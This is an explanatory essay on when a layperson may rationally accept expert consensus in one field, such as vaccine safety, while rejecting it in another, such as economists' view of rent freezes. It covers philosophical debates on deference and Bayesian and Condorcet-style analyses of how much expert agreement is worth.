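# When experts agree: may a layperson trust vaccine science and reject economists?

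## The question and the ideas it depends on

Selective acceptance means accepting what experts agree on in one field while rejecting what they agree on in another. The question of when this is reasonable belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and justified belief. It arises for laypeople, who lack the training to assess the evidence on a subject, and nearly everyone is a layperson on nearly every subject. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts*, an overview of the philosophical literature, gives both vaccines and economics as examples of topics on which many laypeople disagree with the expert consensus. A consensus here is agreement on a specific claim by a large majority of the relevant experts, though how large the majority must be depends on the definition.

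Ruth and Martin are invented examples. Ruth believes that vaccines do not cause autism. She has read none of the studies and relies on the agreement among medical researchers. She also supports a rent freeze in her city, and shrugs when a friend tells her that most economists think it is a bad idea. Martin accepts economists' case against tariffs but distrusts the advice he gets about vaccinating his children. Ruth's combination may sound left-wing and Martin's right-wing, but the question for both is whether either of them is being unreasonable.

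Ruth's friend is right about the economists. The Clark Center's *Housing in New York* polled economists, mostly at leading American universities. Of the 41 who voted, 32 disagreed that a four-year rent freeze for the city's rent-stabilized apartments would substantially improve the availability of affordable housing, six were uncertain and three agreed. Ruth is also right about the medical researchers. In *Vaccines don’t cause autism. Here’s how we know*, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American consumer group, points to decades of research.

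Uneven trust of this kind is common. Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2024), in *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*, asked 2,780 Americans to rate their trust in various kinds of scientist from 1 to 7. Immunologists averaged 5.35 and epidemiologists 5.34. Economists averaged 4.28, lower than every other group except political scientists. Respondents thought economists somewhat less competent than immunologists (5.70 against 6.14) and a good deal less moral (4.68 against 5.63). Each respondent rated only four occupations, so the averages don't show how many people resemble Ruth, and trusting an occupation differs from accepting a particular claim its members make. The pattern is also related to politics. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025), which drew on 7,800 participants, reports that the link between ideology and trust is stronger for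 some scientific occupations than for others.

The consistency argument against Ruth is that she accepts the consensus on vaccines because the experts agree, and economists agree about as strongly on rent control, so she must accept their consensus too. The same argument applies to Martin with the fields swapped. It fails if agreement was never Ruth's only reason for believing the researchers, or if agreement among economists is weaker evidence than agreement among immunologists. Judging either point requires a good deal of groundwork.

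### Why laypeople must rely on experts

Ruth might check both questions for herself, but the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) explained in *Epistemic Dependence* why that cannot work as a general policy. He listed things he believed without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat was of a certain medical type. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these but not for all of them, and some of it would stay out of reach however long he lived. He had struggled with first-year calculus, and suspected that he might never be able to follow the case for relativity.

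Hardwig held that if one person has evidence for a claim, and a second person has good reason to think so, then the second person has good reason to believe the claim too. This remains true even if she has not done the research, could not do it, cannot judge its quality and cannot understand it. He argued that if such beliefs were irrational, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and the more a society knew, the less rational its members would become, which he considered absurd. Shopping around among experts does not restore independence either, since a patient who asks her doctor which cardiologist is good relies on the doctor as well as the cardiologist.

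Experts are in the same position outside their own specialities. An immunologist is a layperson on rents, just as an economist is on vaccines. Experts are often in this position within their specialities too. Hardwig's example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent roughly 50 person-years collecting the data. William Bugg, one of the 99, told him that many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper had been obtained. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that their result might require.

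Hardwig concluded that a layperson cannot rationally refuse to defer to people she acknowledges as experts. Deferring here means believing a claim, or becoming more confident in it, because experts hold it. On this view, Ruth may raise an objection to what economists say, but she has to let economists decide whether it is a good one, because she lacks the training to tell.

Hardwig allowed that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer if she has grounds to think that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, is covering for colleagues or is giving way to pressure within the field. He noticed that such accusations matter more coming from laypeople than from colleagues, because a colleague who suspects bias can test the argument, whereas a layperson can only accept or decline it. On this view, Ruth cannot dismiss the economists just because she reads the housing market differently,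 but she could if she had good reason to suspect them of bias. She could also deny that they are experts on the effects of rent control. Hardwig's rule does not help her decide that, since it covers only the experts she already acknowledges.

### Who counts as an expert

Worsnip distinguishes two meanings of "expert". In the status sense, an expert is anyone the public recognises as an authority on a subject. In the reliability sense, an expert is someone who is usually right about it. People who meet one definition often meet the other, but not always. Grundmann, in *Experts*, gives the examples of charlatans, who have the reputation without the competence, and unrecognised geniuses, for whom the reverse is true.

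Each meaning causes trouble for the advice to trust experts. If "expert" means someone with a certain status, a layperson can identify one by looking up a degree, a university post or a government title. But status does not guarantee reliability. People with impressive titles may be misinformed, may lean towards results that attract grants or suit their politics, and occasionally lie. If "expert" means someone who is usually right, the advice is sound but almost impossible to follow, because checking whether a person is usually right takes some independent way of finding out the truth, and anyone who has that is already close to being an expert. This is Worsnip's dilemma, and it applies to both Ruth and Martin. They can see who has the title of economist or immunologist, but they cannot easily tell who deserves to be believed.

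American vaccine policy has made the gap unusually visible. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, changed its website to suggest that vaccines may cause autism, as Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) reported with some anger. In August 2026 President Trump ordered a reduction in childhood vaccine recommendations. CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls* reported that the order puzzled leading medical groups and that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had produced no evidence linking vaccines to autism. The CDC kept its status as the federal public health agency after changing its website, so it now matters whose "vaccine advice" Martin distrusts. If it is the federal government's, some of his distrust may put him on the side of the medical consensus.

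Several philosophers have looked for a definition that avoids the dilemma. Hardwig defined an expert as someone who has investigated a question in a sustained and systematic way, which a layperson can often check without knowing who is right. But he held that the expert's view is more likely to be correct only where settling the question requires sustained inquiry and such inquiry works. Phrenologists studied skulls for years, but Grundmann denies that the phrenologist Franz Gall was ever an expert, because nobody can competently assess personality from the shape of a skull. He does count the astronomer Ptolemy as an expert in his own time, even though Ptolemy put the earth at the centre. Someone who doubts economists may be making a similar complaint, that they study hard but their methods cannot settle what a rent freeze would do. That complaint is serious, but a layperson would find it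 hard to support.

Worsnip tentatively suggests a compromise in which we treat people as experts if they have that public status and there are no strong positive reasons to think them unreliable. Grundmann proposes something similar for scientists. Laypeople should by default regard members of the scientific community as competent in their own domains, because under good conditions science selects for training, open competition and agreement among independent judges. This default no longer holds once a layperson learns that a field has stopped working this way, as Soviet biology did under Lysenkoism, the officially backed doctrine that rejected genetics. Both proposals put the burden of proof on the doubter, but they allow treating two fields differently if the doubter can point to a difference between them.

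### Evidence about the claim and evidence about the people

A study comparing autism rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated children is direct evidence on whether vaccines cause autism. The fact that researchers who have examined such studies overwhelmingly agree is indirect evidence. Indirect evidence is about the people making the claim, such as their number, track record and interests. Philosophers call direct and indirect evidence first-order and second-order evidence, respectively. For rent control, data on vacancies and new construction after a freeze would be direct evidence, and the 32 votes out of 41 are indirect evidence.

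Ruth and Martin have almost nothing but indirect evidence on either subject, and philosophers have disagreed over whether that counts as evidence at all. Hardwig thought it didn't. He reasoned that the case for a claim gets no stronger when one more person hears that an expert has evidence for it, and that a chain of people relying on one another must end with somebody who has the evidence itself. Worsnip reports that recent work has moved away from this position because it depends on a needlessly narrow idea of evidence. On the newer view, if a reliable person asserts something, the assertion is itself a reason to think it true. That seems right, and it can accommodate most of what Hardwig noticed. When Ruth hears about the vaccine studies, that adds no new data on vaccines, but it should change how confident she is. Hardwig is still right that indirect evidence depends on direct evidence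 further up the chain, so if nobody in a field has good data, its members' agreement is weak evidence.

### What a doubter may be doubting

"I don't trust economists" can express several different attitudes, and the consistency argument bears on them differently.

People may trust a person, a field or a claim. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Someone who trusted Duesberg personally would have accepted his error, while someone who trusted virology as a field would not have. Trust in a field also carries over to its members. *Public perception of scientists* reports an experiment in which respondents rated natural scientists 3 to 11 percentage points more trustworthy than economists.

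Trust in a claim is narrower still. Ruth might doubt economists only about rents, believe them about inflation, and still trust the discipline in general. Members of the Clark Center panel also judge claim by claim. Richard Thaler of the University of Chicago disagreed that the New York freeze would make affordable housing more available, but answered "uncertain" when asked whether it would substantially deter private investment in housing.

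Rejecting a claim also differs from suspending judgement on it, which means neither believing nor disbelieving it. The six panel members who voted "uncertain" on the freeze were not endorsing it. Distrust of a source, even when justified, only takes away a reason for belief. If Ruth discovered that every economist in the poll was a landlord, she could reasonably set the poll aside, but she would need other grounds to believe that rent freezes work. Hardwig recommended suspending judgement when experts are divided, arguing that a layperson's casual inquiry will not settle what years of professional inquiry have left open.

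Even if Martin suspends judgement, he still has to decide what to do, because his children will either have the vaccine by a certain age or not. He has to consider both which answer looks more likely and how bad each mistake would be.

### Mistrust and distrust

Mistrust is a weaker form of doubt about a source than distrust. Drawing on earlier philosophers, Kelsall (2023), in *The Rationality of COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy*, describes mistrust as being unsure whether a source is trustworthy and trying to find out. A mistrustful person withholds trust until she has an answer, whereas a distrustful person has already judged that the source is dishonest, incompetent or wrong.

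Kelsall applies the distinction to people who accept that COVID-19 vaccines are generally safe and effective but doubt that they should take one themselves. They often cite what Kelsall calls exception information, facts that may make their own case different. Occasionally such a fact is decisive. Someone who knows she is allergic to an ingredient can refuse the vaccine and distrust anyone who recommends it to her, even if she cannot explain the biology of the allergy. More often the information is only suggestive. A pregnant woman may know that researchers often leave pregnant women out of trials, and she may have a friend who miscarried after a vaccination. These facts make mistrust reasonable because they justify asking questions, but they do not justify distrust because they do not show that the recommendation is bad.

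In Kelsall's view, once she has raised the doubt, she also has a duty to resolve it by taking it to a medical professional. She may reasonably go on mistrusting if the doctor dismisses her doubt without giving reasons, but she should accept the answer if the doctor explains what trials in pregnant women have shown. Settling the matter alone is a poor substitute, because the evidence available to a layperson usually cannot distinguish between the possible explanations. For example, a person who feels ill after an injection cannot tell from the feeling whether the vaccine or her anxiety about it is the cause, while specialists have ways of finding out.

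Some of this applies to Martin. If one of his children has an allergy or a bad reaction on record, he has grounds for mistrust and an obvious person to ask. But a general worry about autism concerns what vaccines do across whole populations, and facts about one family have little bearing on it. Kelsall was also writing about a new vaccine technology and judged that the science on it was still emerging, whereas researchers have studied the supposed link between vaccines and autism for decades.

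Ruth has a harder time turning mistrust into a settled view. Most people can see a doctor, while hardly anyone has an economist to ask. She can read the short comments that some panel members attach to their votes, but she cannot put her own case to them and hear a reply. This is a reason to be patient with people who stay unsure about economics longer than about medicine, but it does not justify dismissing economics.

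Martin may believe that drug companies have bought the paediatricians, and Ruth that economists serve property owners. Worsnip argues that sincerely holding such a theory is not enough to make refusal rational; there must be good evidence that it is true. Worsnip grants that money and politics sometimes distort research, that people who raise the possibility are not all conspiracy theorists, and that a person can rationally doubt experts who are in fact reliable. Worsnip also suggests that doubters examine the sources they prefer as critically as the ones they reject. Ruth would then examine the tenants' campaigns whose leaflets she believes, and Martin the websites where he reads about vaccines.

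## How much weight an expert's word should get

Suppose Ruth accepts that economists are experts on rents and has no evidence that anyone has paid them to reach their view. She still thinks they are wrong about the rent freeze, because regulated rents have let two of her friends stay in the city. Some philosophers hold that she should set her opinion aside and believe whatever the economists believe. This is full deference, which philosophers usually call preemption. Others hold that she should treat the economists' view as strong evidence and weigh it along with everything else she knows.

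### The case for full deference

The idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's work on political authority. Raz held that an authority's directive replaces a person's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Linda Zagzebski later applied this to belief. In one of her examples, which Lackey discusses critically in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing her hurry against the likely fine. She knows she is in a hurry but no longer counts it as a reason. Zagzebski thinks we should treat an authority's beliefs the same way, provided we have judged conscientiously that we are more likely to reach the truth by following the authority than by working the question out ourselves.

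Raz's main argument concerns someone who knows that, on a certain range of questions, she makes more mistakes than an authority does. If she makes up her own mind first and then adds some weight for the authority's verdict, the added weight will sometimes change her mind, and on those questions she will err only as often as the authority. Where she still disagrees, she will err more often. She can therefore match the authority's record only by never contradicting it.

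Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats pick green every time and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern, picking green about three times in four, so they are right only about 62% of the time.

Michael Huemer (2005) reached a similar conclusion by a simpler route in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* He compared three ways an ordinary person might approach a public controversy: adopting the view that most experts hold, suspending judgement at once, or assessing the arguments herself and giving the experts' opinions no weight of their own. Huemer likened this to choosing between an instrument that is 80% accurate and one that is 60% accurate. You might use the better instrument, or use neither if 80% is not good enough, but you would never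 use the worse one. He thought this held even if the worse instrument was your own eyes.

If you think through a question on which the experts agree and reach their conclusion, you gain nothing. If you disagree with them, you are more likely to be mistaken than they are. If you remain undecided, you have probably missed a truth you could have learned by accepting their view. Huemer also asked professors to imagine a sincere student who has passed a critical thinking course, studied the foundations of ethics and reached a firm conclusion. No professor would adopt that conclusion on the student's word. But if the student's use of the method is too unreliable for the professor to trust the result, it is hard to see why the student should trust it.

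In *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, Grundmann defends full deference with a different argument. Suppose Bryan, who is very good at mental arithmetic, tells you within seconds that 175,998 plus 22,453 is 198,451. If your own sum agrees with his, it makes no difference. If it differs, you have almost certainly made a mistake. Grundmann thinks laypeople are usually in this position with experts, because an expert has normally considered the kinds of evidence a layperson has and judged them more skilfully. He concludes that a layperson who departs from the expert's view is probably mistaken, and that she cannot rationally use her own reasons on the subject. He compares this to seeing red objects and then learning that a red lamp is shining on them. Their red appearance, however vivid, is then no longer evidence of their colour.

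Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, adds that the layperson must have no reason to think that she holds evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on reasons from outside the field, or that the same evidence allows more than one rational answer. Ruth's knowledge of her friends does not count as evidence the experts lack, even though economists have never met them. Grundmann requires only that experts have considered evidence of that type, and economists know that some tenants in regulated flats benefit.

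### The case for weighing

Lackey thinks that experts should act as advisers, as they do in a courtroom. Jurors often hear competing experts and reach a verdict on all the evidence. They aren't required to believe a particular expert, and if they were, there would be little point in having a jury.

Lackey's best-known objection concerns absurd testimony. Suppose a pastor you trust on moral matters tells you that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all your own reasons, it is rational to believe him. Zagzebski considered a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and answered that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey replied that the prescription seems crazy only because of what the patient already knows, so the patient is weighing evidence after all.

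Grundmann concedes that Zagzebski's answer fails, since a patient cannot dismiss an expert by using a reason that the expert's word has already displaced. He argues instead that an expert's word displaces only reasons belonging to the expert's subject. The patient may still notice that she has never heard of anyone taking 4,000 pills an hour, which suggests that other doctors would disagree. She may also use logic, or knowledge from other fields. He accepts that a patient in an isolated community with a single doctor would have no such resources and could rationally believe the prescription. It seems more natural to say that she knows enough about pills to refuse.

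Lackey also thinks that following an expert except when you are certain the expert is wrong would beat constant deference. Grundmann doubts that a layperson's certainty is worth much. He cites the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a car is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, the host opens another that has no car behind it, and the player may then switch. About 85% of people keep their first choice because the two remaining doors look equally good, but switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds. The example is fair, though most of us would be right to trust our certainty about the pills. Worsnip points out that the objection from absurdity is stronger against a lone expert than against a consensus. It is hard to imagine most genuine experts in a field saying something absurd, and if they did, it is not obvious that a layperson should refuse to believe it.

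Another objection is that full deference can make cults look rational. A person who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that their teachings are a better guide than her own reasoning. Martin may be in a milder version of her situation. Levy (2026) argues in *What should educators do about bad beliefs?* that people who reject settled expert opinion are mostly believing people they trust, as everyone does. Telling Martin to defer will not help if he defers to the wrong people.

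Lackey has since raised the case of an untrustworthy authority in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021). One of her examples is an American gynaecologist who used his medical expertise to assault thousands of patients over 30 years. If such a doctor tells a patient that a procedure is standard, he is speaking within his field, so full deference seems to require her to believe him and ignore her own alarm. Hexsel examines this example in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* and replies that we owe deference to what experts believe, whereas this doctor does not believe what he is saying. If he has already behaved wrongly, the patient has good reason to doubt his sincerity. The case is harder if he reassures her beforehand, when she has no reason to doubt him. She must then be free to count what she notices afterwards against his word.

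Checking the doctor's qualifications would not have exposed him. Jäger (2024), in *False Authorities*, distinguishes predatory experts, who are competent and abuse their position, from quacks, who wrongly believe they are competent, and charlatans, who know or believe they are not. For a layperson, then, an expert's reliability has to mean how often their statements are true, which depends on honesty as well as skill.

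### A worked example

Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question start out equally likely. An expert who is right 90% of the time says yes. You are right 60% of the time on such questions, and after thinking about it independently, you say no.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the two answers by multiplying odds. The expert is nine times as likely to say yes when yes is correct as when it is wrong (0.9 against 0.1). You are 1.5 times as likely to say no when no is correct as when it is wrong (0.6 against 0.4). Because the answers conflict, dividing nine by 1.5 gives the combined odds, which are 6 to 1 in favour of yes, a probability of about 86%.

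Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 100 such questions, you and the expert are both right on 54, the expert alone is right on 36, you alone are right on 6, and you are both wrong on 4. So you disagree on 42, and the expert is right on 36 of those.

Now suppose that the expert is right only 55% of the time. The expert's yes then gives odds of only 1.22 to 1 (0.55 / 0.45). Dividing by 1.5 gives 0.81 to 1, so the probability of yes falls to about 45%, and your answer is now slightly more likely than the expert's.

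| How often the expert is right | Chance of yes if you say no | Chance of yes if you also say yes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 93% |
| 80% | 73% | 86% |
| 70% | 61% | 78% |
| 60% | 50% | 69% |
| 55% | 45% | 65% |

Raz was right that holding out against an expert leads to more mistakes. Someone who always follows the 90% expert gets 90 questions in 100 right, while Raz's imagined person, who holds out in a random half of the disagreements, gets 75 because she gives her own opinion too much weight. A person who weighs both opinions correctly never holds out against this expert, because the expert's answer is always the likelier one. She also gets 90 right, and she is sensibly less confident when she and the expert disagree. This supports Lackey, who argued that an expert's word could win every time without cancelling the other reasons.

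People probably do give themselves too much weight, which was Huemer's objection to weighing your own impression alongside the experts' opinions. He thought your impression should count for less than any single expert's, so among many experts it would hardly change the total, and the small gain was not worth the risk of overrating yourself. Grundmann has a similar worry. In his example, an expert thinks a claim is 55% likely, a layperson thinks it is 10% likely, and she trusts the expert twice as much as herself. The weighted average is 40%, so she ends up disbelieving something the expert weakly believes. Her opinion has this much influence because it is so extreme. Whether it should have that influence depends on how often she is right when she feels that sure, and the Monty Hall players give little reason to expect that she often is.

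The calculation also assumes that your judgement is separate evidence. If Grundmann is right that the expert has already taken account of everything you know, your "no" adds nothing, and the probability of yes stays at 90% with the first expert and 55% with the second. This hardly matters with the 90% expert, because most people would believe the same thing at 86% as at 90%. With the 55% expert, it determines which answer is more likely. The two sides also agree when the layperson cannot assess the evidence at all. Worsnip's example is untrained people looking at raw climate data. In the calculation, they would be right about half the time, so their judgement would add nothing to the expert's.

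Both sides can also agree that full deference makes sense only when the expert is clearly better. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, says we would not normally regard someone who is right 80% of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. By Bayes' rule, if those two disagree, the better one has only about a 53% chance of being right.

So Ruth's contrary opinion matters only if economists are about as unreliable on this question as she is. Reliability has to be judged question by question, because economists could be right 90% of the time about one kind of policy and 55% about another, and the same could be true of doctors. When reliability differs in this way, it can be reasonable to accept some expert claims and doubt others, both between fields and within one. But Ruth needs evidence of the difference, and disliking an answer doesn't show that the experts are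 less reliable on that question.

Even if economists were no better than a coin toss on rents, she would have only her own 60% confidence that they were wrong. The example also has only one expert, and the 32 economists who doubted the freeze count for more than one. How much more depends on how independently they reached their views.

The even starting point matters too. Suppose the patient began by thinking there was one chance in a thousand that anyone should take 4,000 pills an hour. The word of a doctor who is right 90% of the time would raise that to just under 1%. Someone who favours weighing can thus explain why absurd testimony fails. But anyone can also dismiss any expert by starting out sure enough. The patient's starting point rests on a lifetime of hearing about ordinary prescriptions. Martin's suspicion of vaccines and Ruth's faith in rent freezes need some comparable support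 before they can outweigh an expert's word.

### When experts disagree

Where there is no consensus, Huemer agrees with Hardwig that the layperson should suspend judgement, and for much the same reason. Studying the question would either leave her undecided, which gains her nothing, or give her an opinion she has little reason to trust. Huemer adds that the size of the majority she should require before deferring depends on how much she minds being wrong compared with missing a truth.

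If 100 experts split 60 to 40 on a question, at most 60 of them are right. Picking a favourite expert is therefore a poor method, and Worsnip adds that people who do so tend to pick someone who already agrees with them.

But a split among experts can still be informative. Suppose ten experts, each right 60% of the time, judge a question separately, and six say yes while four say no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the probability of yes is now about 69%. Huemer could reasonably say that 69% is too low for belief, but it would still be a mistake to treat the two answers as equally likely, especially for someone who has to act. Suspending judgement should mean holding a middling degree of confidence, set partly by the balance of expert opinion.

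The cause of the disagreement also matters. Huemer's example is whether gun control is desirable, and experts could disagree about that even if they agreed about what a gun law would do. He allows that thinking for yourself may be your best option if something makes the experts less able than ordinary people to assess the arguments, or if many of them have not seriously tried. The possibility that experts are biased is not enough, because laypeople are biased too.

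None of this helps Ruth. The panel was nowhere near an even split on the freeze, so Huemer would tell her to defer.

Huemer noticed a problem with applying his rule to his own argument. Most philosophers recommended critical thinking, so a layperson who followed the experts would reject his advice to follow them. He replied that he was addressing the philosophers, who had to judge the argument on its merits before anyone could defer to them about it. Philosophers remain divided, and Jäger's survey lists both defenders and critics of full deference. By Huemer's rule, then, a layperson should suspend judgement about whether to defer fully. She can still give expert opinion a great deal of weight, since the main parties to the dispute all accept that much.

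### Whether to read the other side

If laypeople judge evidence poorly, it may be better for them not to see some of it. Millar argues in *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity* that where scientists have reached a clear consensus, laypeople have a duty to avoid unnecessary exposure to articles, videos and lectures that contradict it. The duty applies whatever the person already believes, and even if the material comes from a legitimate scientist. Experts are exempt because they know enough to spot the errors and may learn something. Millar does not say what laypeople must believe, and they remain free to study the case for the consensus.

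The argument rests on psychological research. We tend to reject a false claim when it conflicts with something we already know, and a layperson knows little that could conflict with it. In one experiment that Millar describes, people read statements about a fictional crime and tended to treat even those labelled as dubious as true. In another, people who read a statement three times over two weeks judged it probably or certainly true almost 70% of the time, despite a warning that the source was unreliable. Corrections help only partly, and in a 2019 study covering a wide range of cases, their benefit was no longer detectable after three days.

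This is good evidence that exposure does harm, but the rule is hard to apply. Millar's example of a clear consensus is climate change, on which about 85% of the relevant scientists who express a view agree, and more than 95% of the papers that take a position support the consensus. In the rent freeze poll, 78% of the economists who voted took the majority view. Whether Ruth should throw away the tenants' leaflets depends on how much agreement makes a consensus clear, and on whether economics is one of the sciences Millar has in mind. The rule applies more clearly to Martin, but the result is strange, because he would have to avoid the CDC's altered page on autism, which is itself anti-consensus material.

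John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic source for the opposite view. According to Worsnip's summary of the tradition that follows Mill, a society is better at finding the truth when some people challenge accepted opinion, because this forces others to examine it. Many former consensus views were overturned this way. Worsnip adds that people who always defer may never learn to judge for themselves, and so remain dependent. Vaidya's *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking* objects that Huemer values critical thinking only for its reliability, and ties its value to forming what Vaidya calls a critical identity.

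Mill's argument is about what is good for a society, and it does not show that a particular layperson should believe the dissenters. Ruth could agree that economics needs critics and still think most economists are probably right. Defenders of deference can also leave criticism to experts. Grundmann does not require experts to defer to one another, and he suggests that a layperson who wants to understand a subject can practise reasoning about it. An amateur mathematician, for example, can believe a theorem on an expert's word and still try to prove it.

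Leaving dissent to experts works as long as the field tolerates dissent. Under Lysenkoism, Soviet biologists could see that the official doctrine was a fraud, but a layperson who ignored everything that contradicted the apparent consensus would never have heard from them. Grundmann replies that laypeople were very unlikely to detect the fraud by reasoning about biology themselves. That is probably true, but they could have learned that geneticists were losing their posts. So Millar's rule is too strict if it keeps people from finding out how a field treats its dissenters. They can usually learn that from reporting on the dispute, without spending much time on the dissenters' videos.

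## Why agreement among experts is evidence, and when it is weak evidence

One economist who is right 60% of the time gives Ruth little reason to change her mind about the rent freeze, but agreement among many such economists could give her a very strong one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the theorem behind this idea in 1785.

### Condorcet's theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the modern version of the jury theorem. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, and that this chance is above one half. It also assumes that voters are independent, so learning whether one is right gives no clue about the others. If so, the majority's chance of being right rises with each pair of voters added and approaches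 certainty as the group grows.

Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. With three voters, the chance that all three are right is 21.6% and the chance that exactly two are right is 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 voters the majority is right 75.3% of the time, and with 101 it is right 97.9% of the time. The voters behave like tosses of a coin weighted slightly towards heads, which may well give more tails than heads in three tosses but seldom will in 101. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. When each is right only 40% of the time, the majority among 101 voters is right about 2% of the time.

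Condorcet's theorem gives too much confidence in Ruth's case. If each panel member is right 60% of the time and all of them judge independently, each vote multiplies the odds in favor of its side by 1.5. Thirty-two economists denied that the freeze would help and three thought it would, so the net 29 votes turn even odds into odds of more than 100,000 to 1 that it would not help. Nobody should be that sure about housing policy because of one poll. At least one of Condorcet's assumptions must be false here, and independence is the most doubtful.

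### Followers, copiers and checkers

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If the guru is right 90% of the time, the odds that the guru's opinion is true are 9 to 1. Hearing a follower repeat it adds no evidence, because the follower would have repeated it whether it was true or false. The same holds for a thousand followers, even though each is right as often as the guru.

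On Goldman's test, a second person's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first person when he is right than when he is wrong. A follower who agrees 80% of the time when the guru is right and 80% of the time when the guru is wrong adds nothing. The second person can pass by reaching the opinion separately, as when two scientists run separate experiments, or by starting from the first person's reasons, looking for flaws, and accepting the conclusion only after finding none. A small group that passes can outweigh a larger one that doesn't, so Goldman would not side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

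Experts rarely resemble the guru's followers, as Lackey has argued. Worsnip agrees that experts at least check some of one another's work and decide which claims to pass on. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains the argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six. If Chad copies blindly, the chance that the answer is right stays at 83%. If he checks her work and catches half her mistakes, without ever changing a correct answer, his agreement raises the chance to 91%. If he solves the problem separately and is as good as she is, his agreement raises it to 96%. Peer review probably resembles the middle case, since a referee who reads a vaccine study catches some errors but does not repeat the study.

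Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle that wholly dependent opinions never add weight. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the reasoning with the example of a weather forecaster. People who repeat her forecasts may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging forecasters, so if sensible people who know her record follow her, that is some evidence that she deserves their trust.

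Barnett considers a similar case, in which Chad satisfies himself that Beth is good at logic before he copies her. In Barnett's view, the useful evidence is Chad's good opinion of Beth, which would count just as much if Chad fell ill and missed the exam. That seems right, and it limits how much Coady's point can strengthen the evidence from a consensus. If economists trust a leading researcher on housing, their trust tells Ruth something about that researcher. But she should count it once, as a reference, and not again each time one of them repeats the researcher's findings.

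Opinions can also be dependent when nobody has copied anybody. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge the sex of chickens by their strut, while a woman called Dawn judges by their head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely. The millions' agreement is no stronger evidence than one of their verdicts, because anyone who knew their method and heard one verdict could have predicted the rest.

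In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) distinguishes deciding for oneself from having a different perspective, and argues that groups of experts need both. Members of the Clark Center panel cast their own votes, but many learned the same model of supply and demand as students. Goldman thought this kind of overlap was so common that a layperson should not assume by default that experts are independent.

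### How many opinions a crowd is worth

Most experts fall between copying one another and full independence. Statisticians describe the overlap in their errors with a correlation, r, which is 0 if one expert's errors give no information about another's and 1 if the experts always err together.

The usual formula starts from how much an average opinion would vary by chance. If a single opinion has variance v (a measure of spread), the average of n independent opinions has variance v/n. If every pair of opinions has correlation r, the variance of the average is larger, at v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting this equal to the variance for a smaller number of independent opinions gives the effective number:

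n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Forty experts with a correlation of r = 0.3 count as about three independent ones, and a thousand count as 3.3. Adding experts never raises the effective number above 1/r. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the same ceiling and gives the example of a committee of a thousand with a correlation of 0.1, which counts as about ten people. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found much the same for sources that estimate a quantity.

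The majority's accuracy depends on how the experts' opinions are connected as well as how strongly, so the effective number alone does not determine it. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a model in which, with probability r, all the experts copy a single opinion, and otherwise each judges separately. If r = 0.3 and there are 101 experts who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 87% of the time, compared with 65% for three independent experts. Ruth should therefore treat "about three" as a warning that the count of 32 is inflated, not as a measure of how likely the economists are to be right.

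If Ruth knew nothing about how the economists' errors were correlated, she might be even more cautious. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2023), by de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, identifies the strategy with the best guaranteed result when sources might be correlated in the worst possible way. With two options and two possible states of the world, that strategy is to use a single source and ignore the others. Ruth need not be so pessimistic, because she knows a little about how economists work. But she needs some reason to think their errors are partly independent before she treats their agreement as stronger evidence than one economist's opinion.

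### The limit set by shared error

Experts who never discuss a question may still use the same evidence, concepts and methods to answer it. This usually helps them all, but sometimes the evidence available to everyone is misleading.

Suppose experts are still right 60% of the time on average, but the evidence is helpful on three quarters of questions and misleading on the rest. Each expert is right 70% of the time when the evidence is helpful and 30% of the time when it is misleading. Within each kind of question, the experts' errors are independent.

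| Number of experts | Majority right, full independence | Majority right, evidence misleading on a quarter of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| 1,001 | over 99.99% | 75% |

In the right-hand column, the majority can do no better than the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a revised theorem with this limit, in which larger groups are more reliable but even an enormous group remains fallible. It presents this result as more realistic than Condorcet's, in which a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

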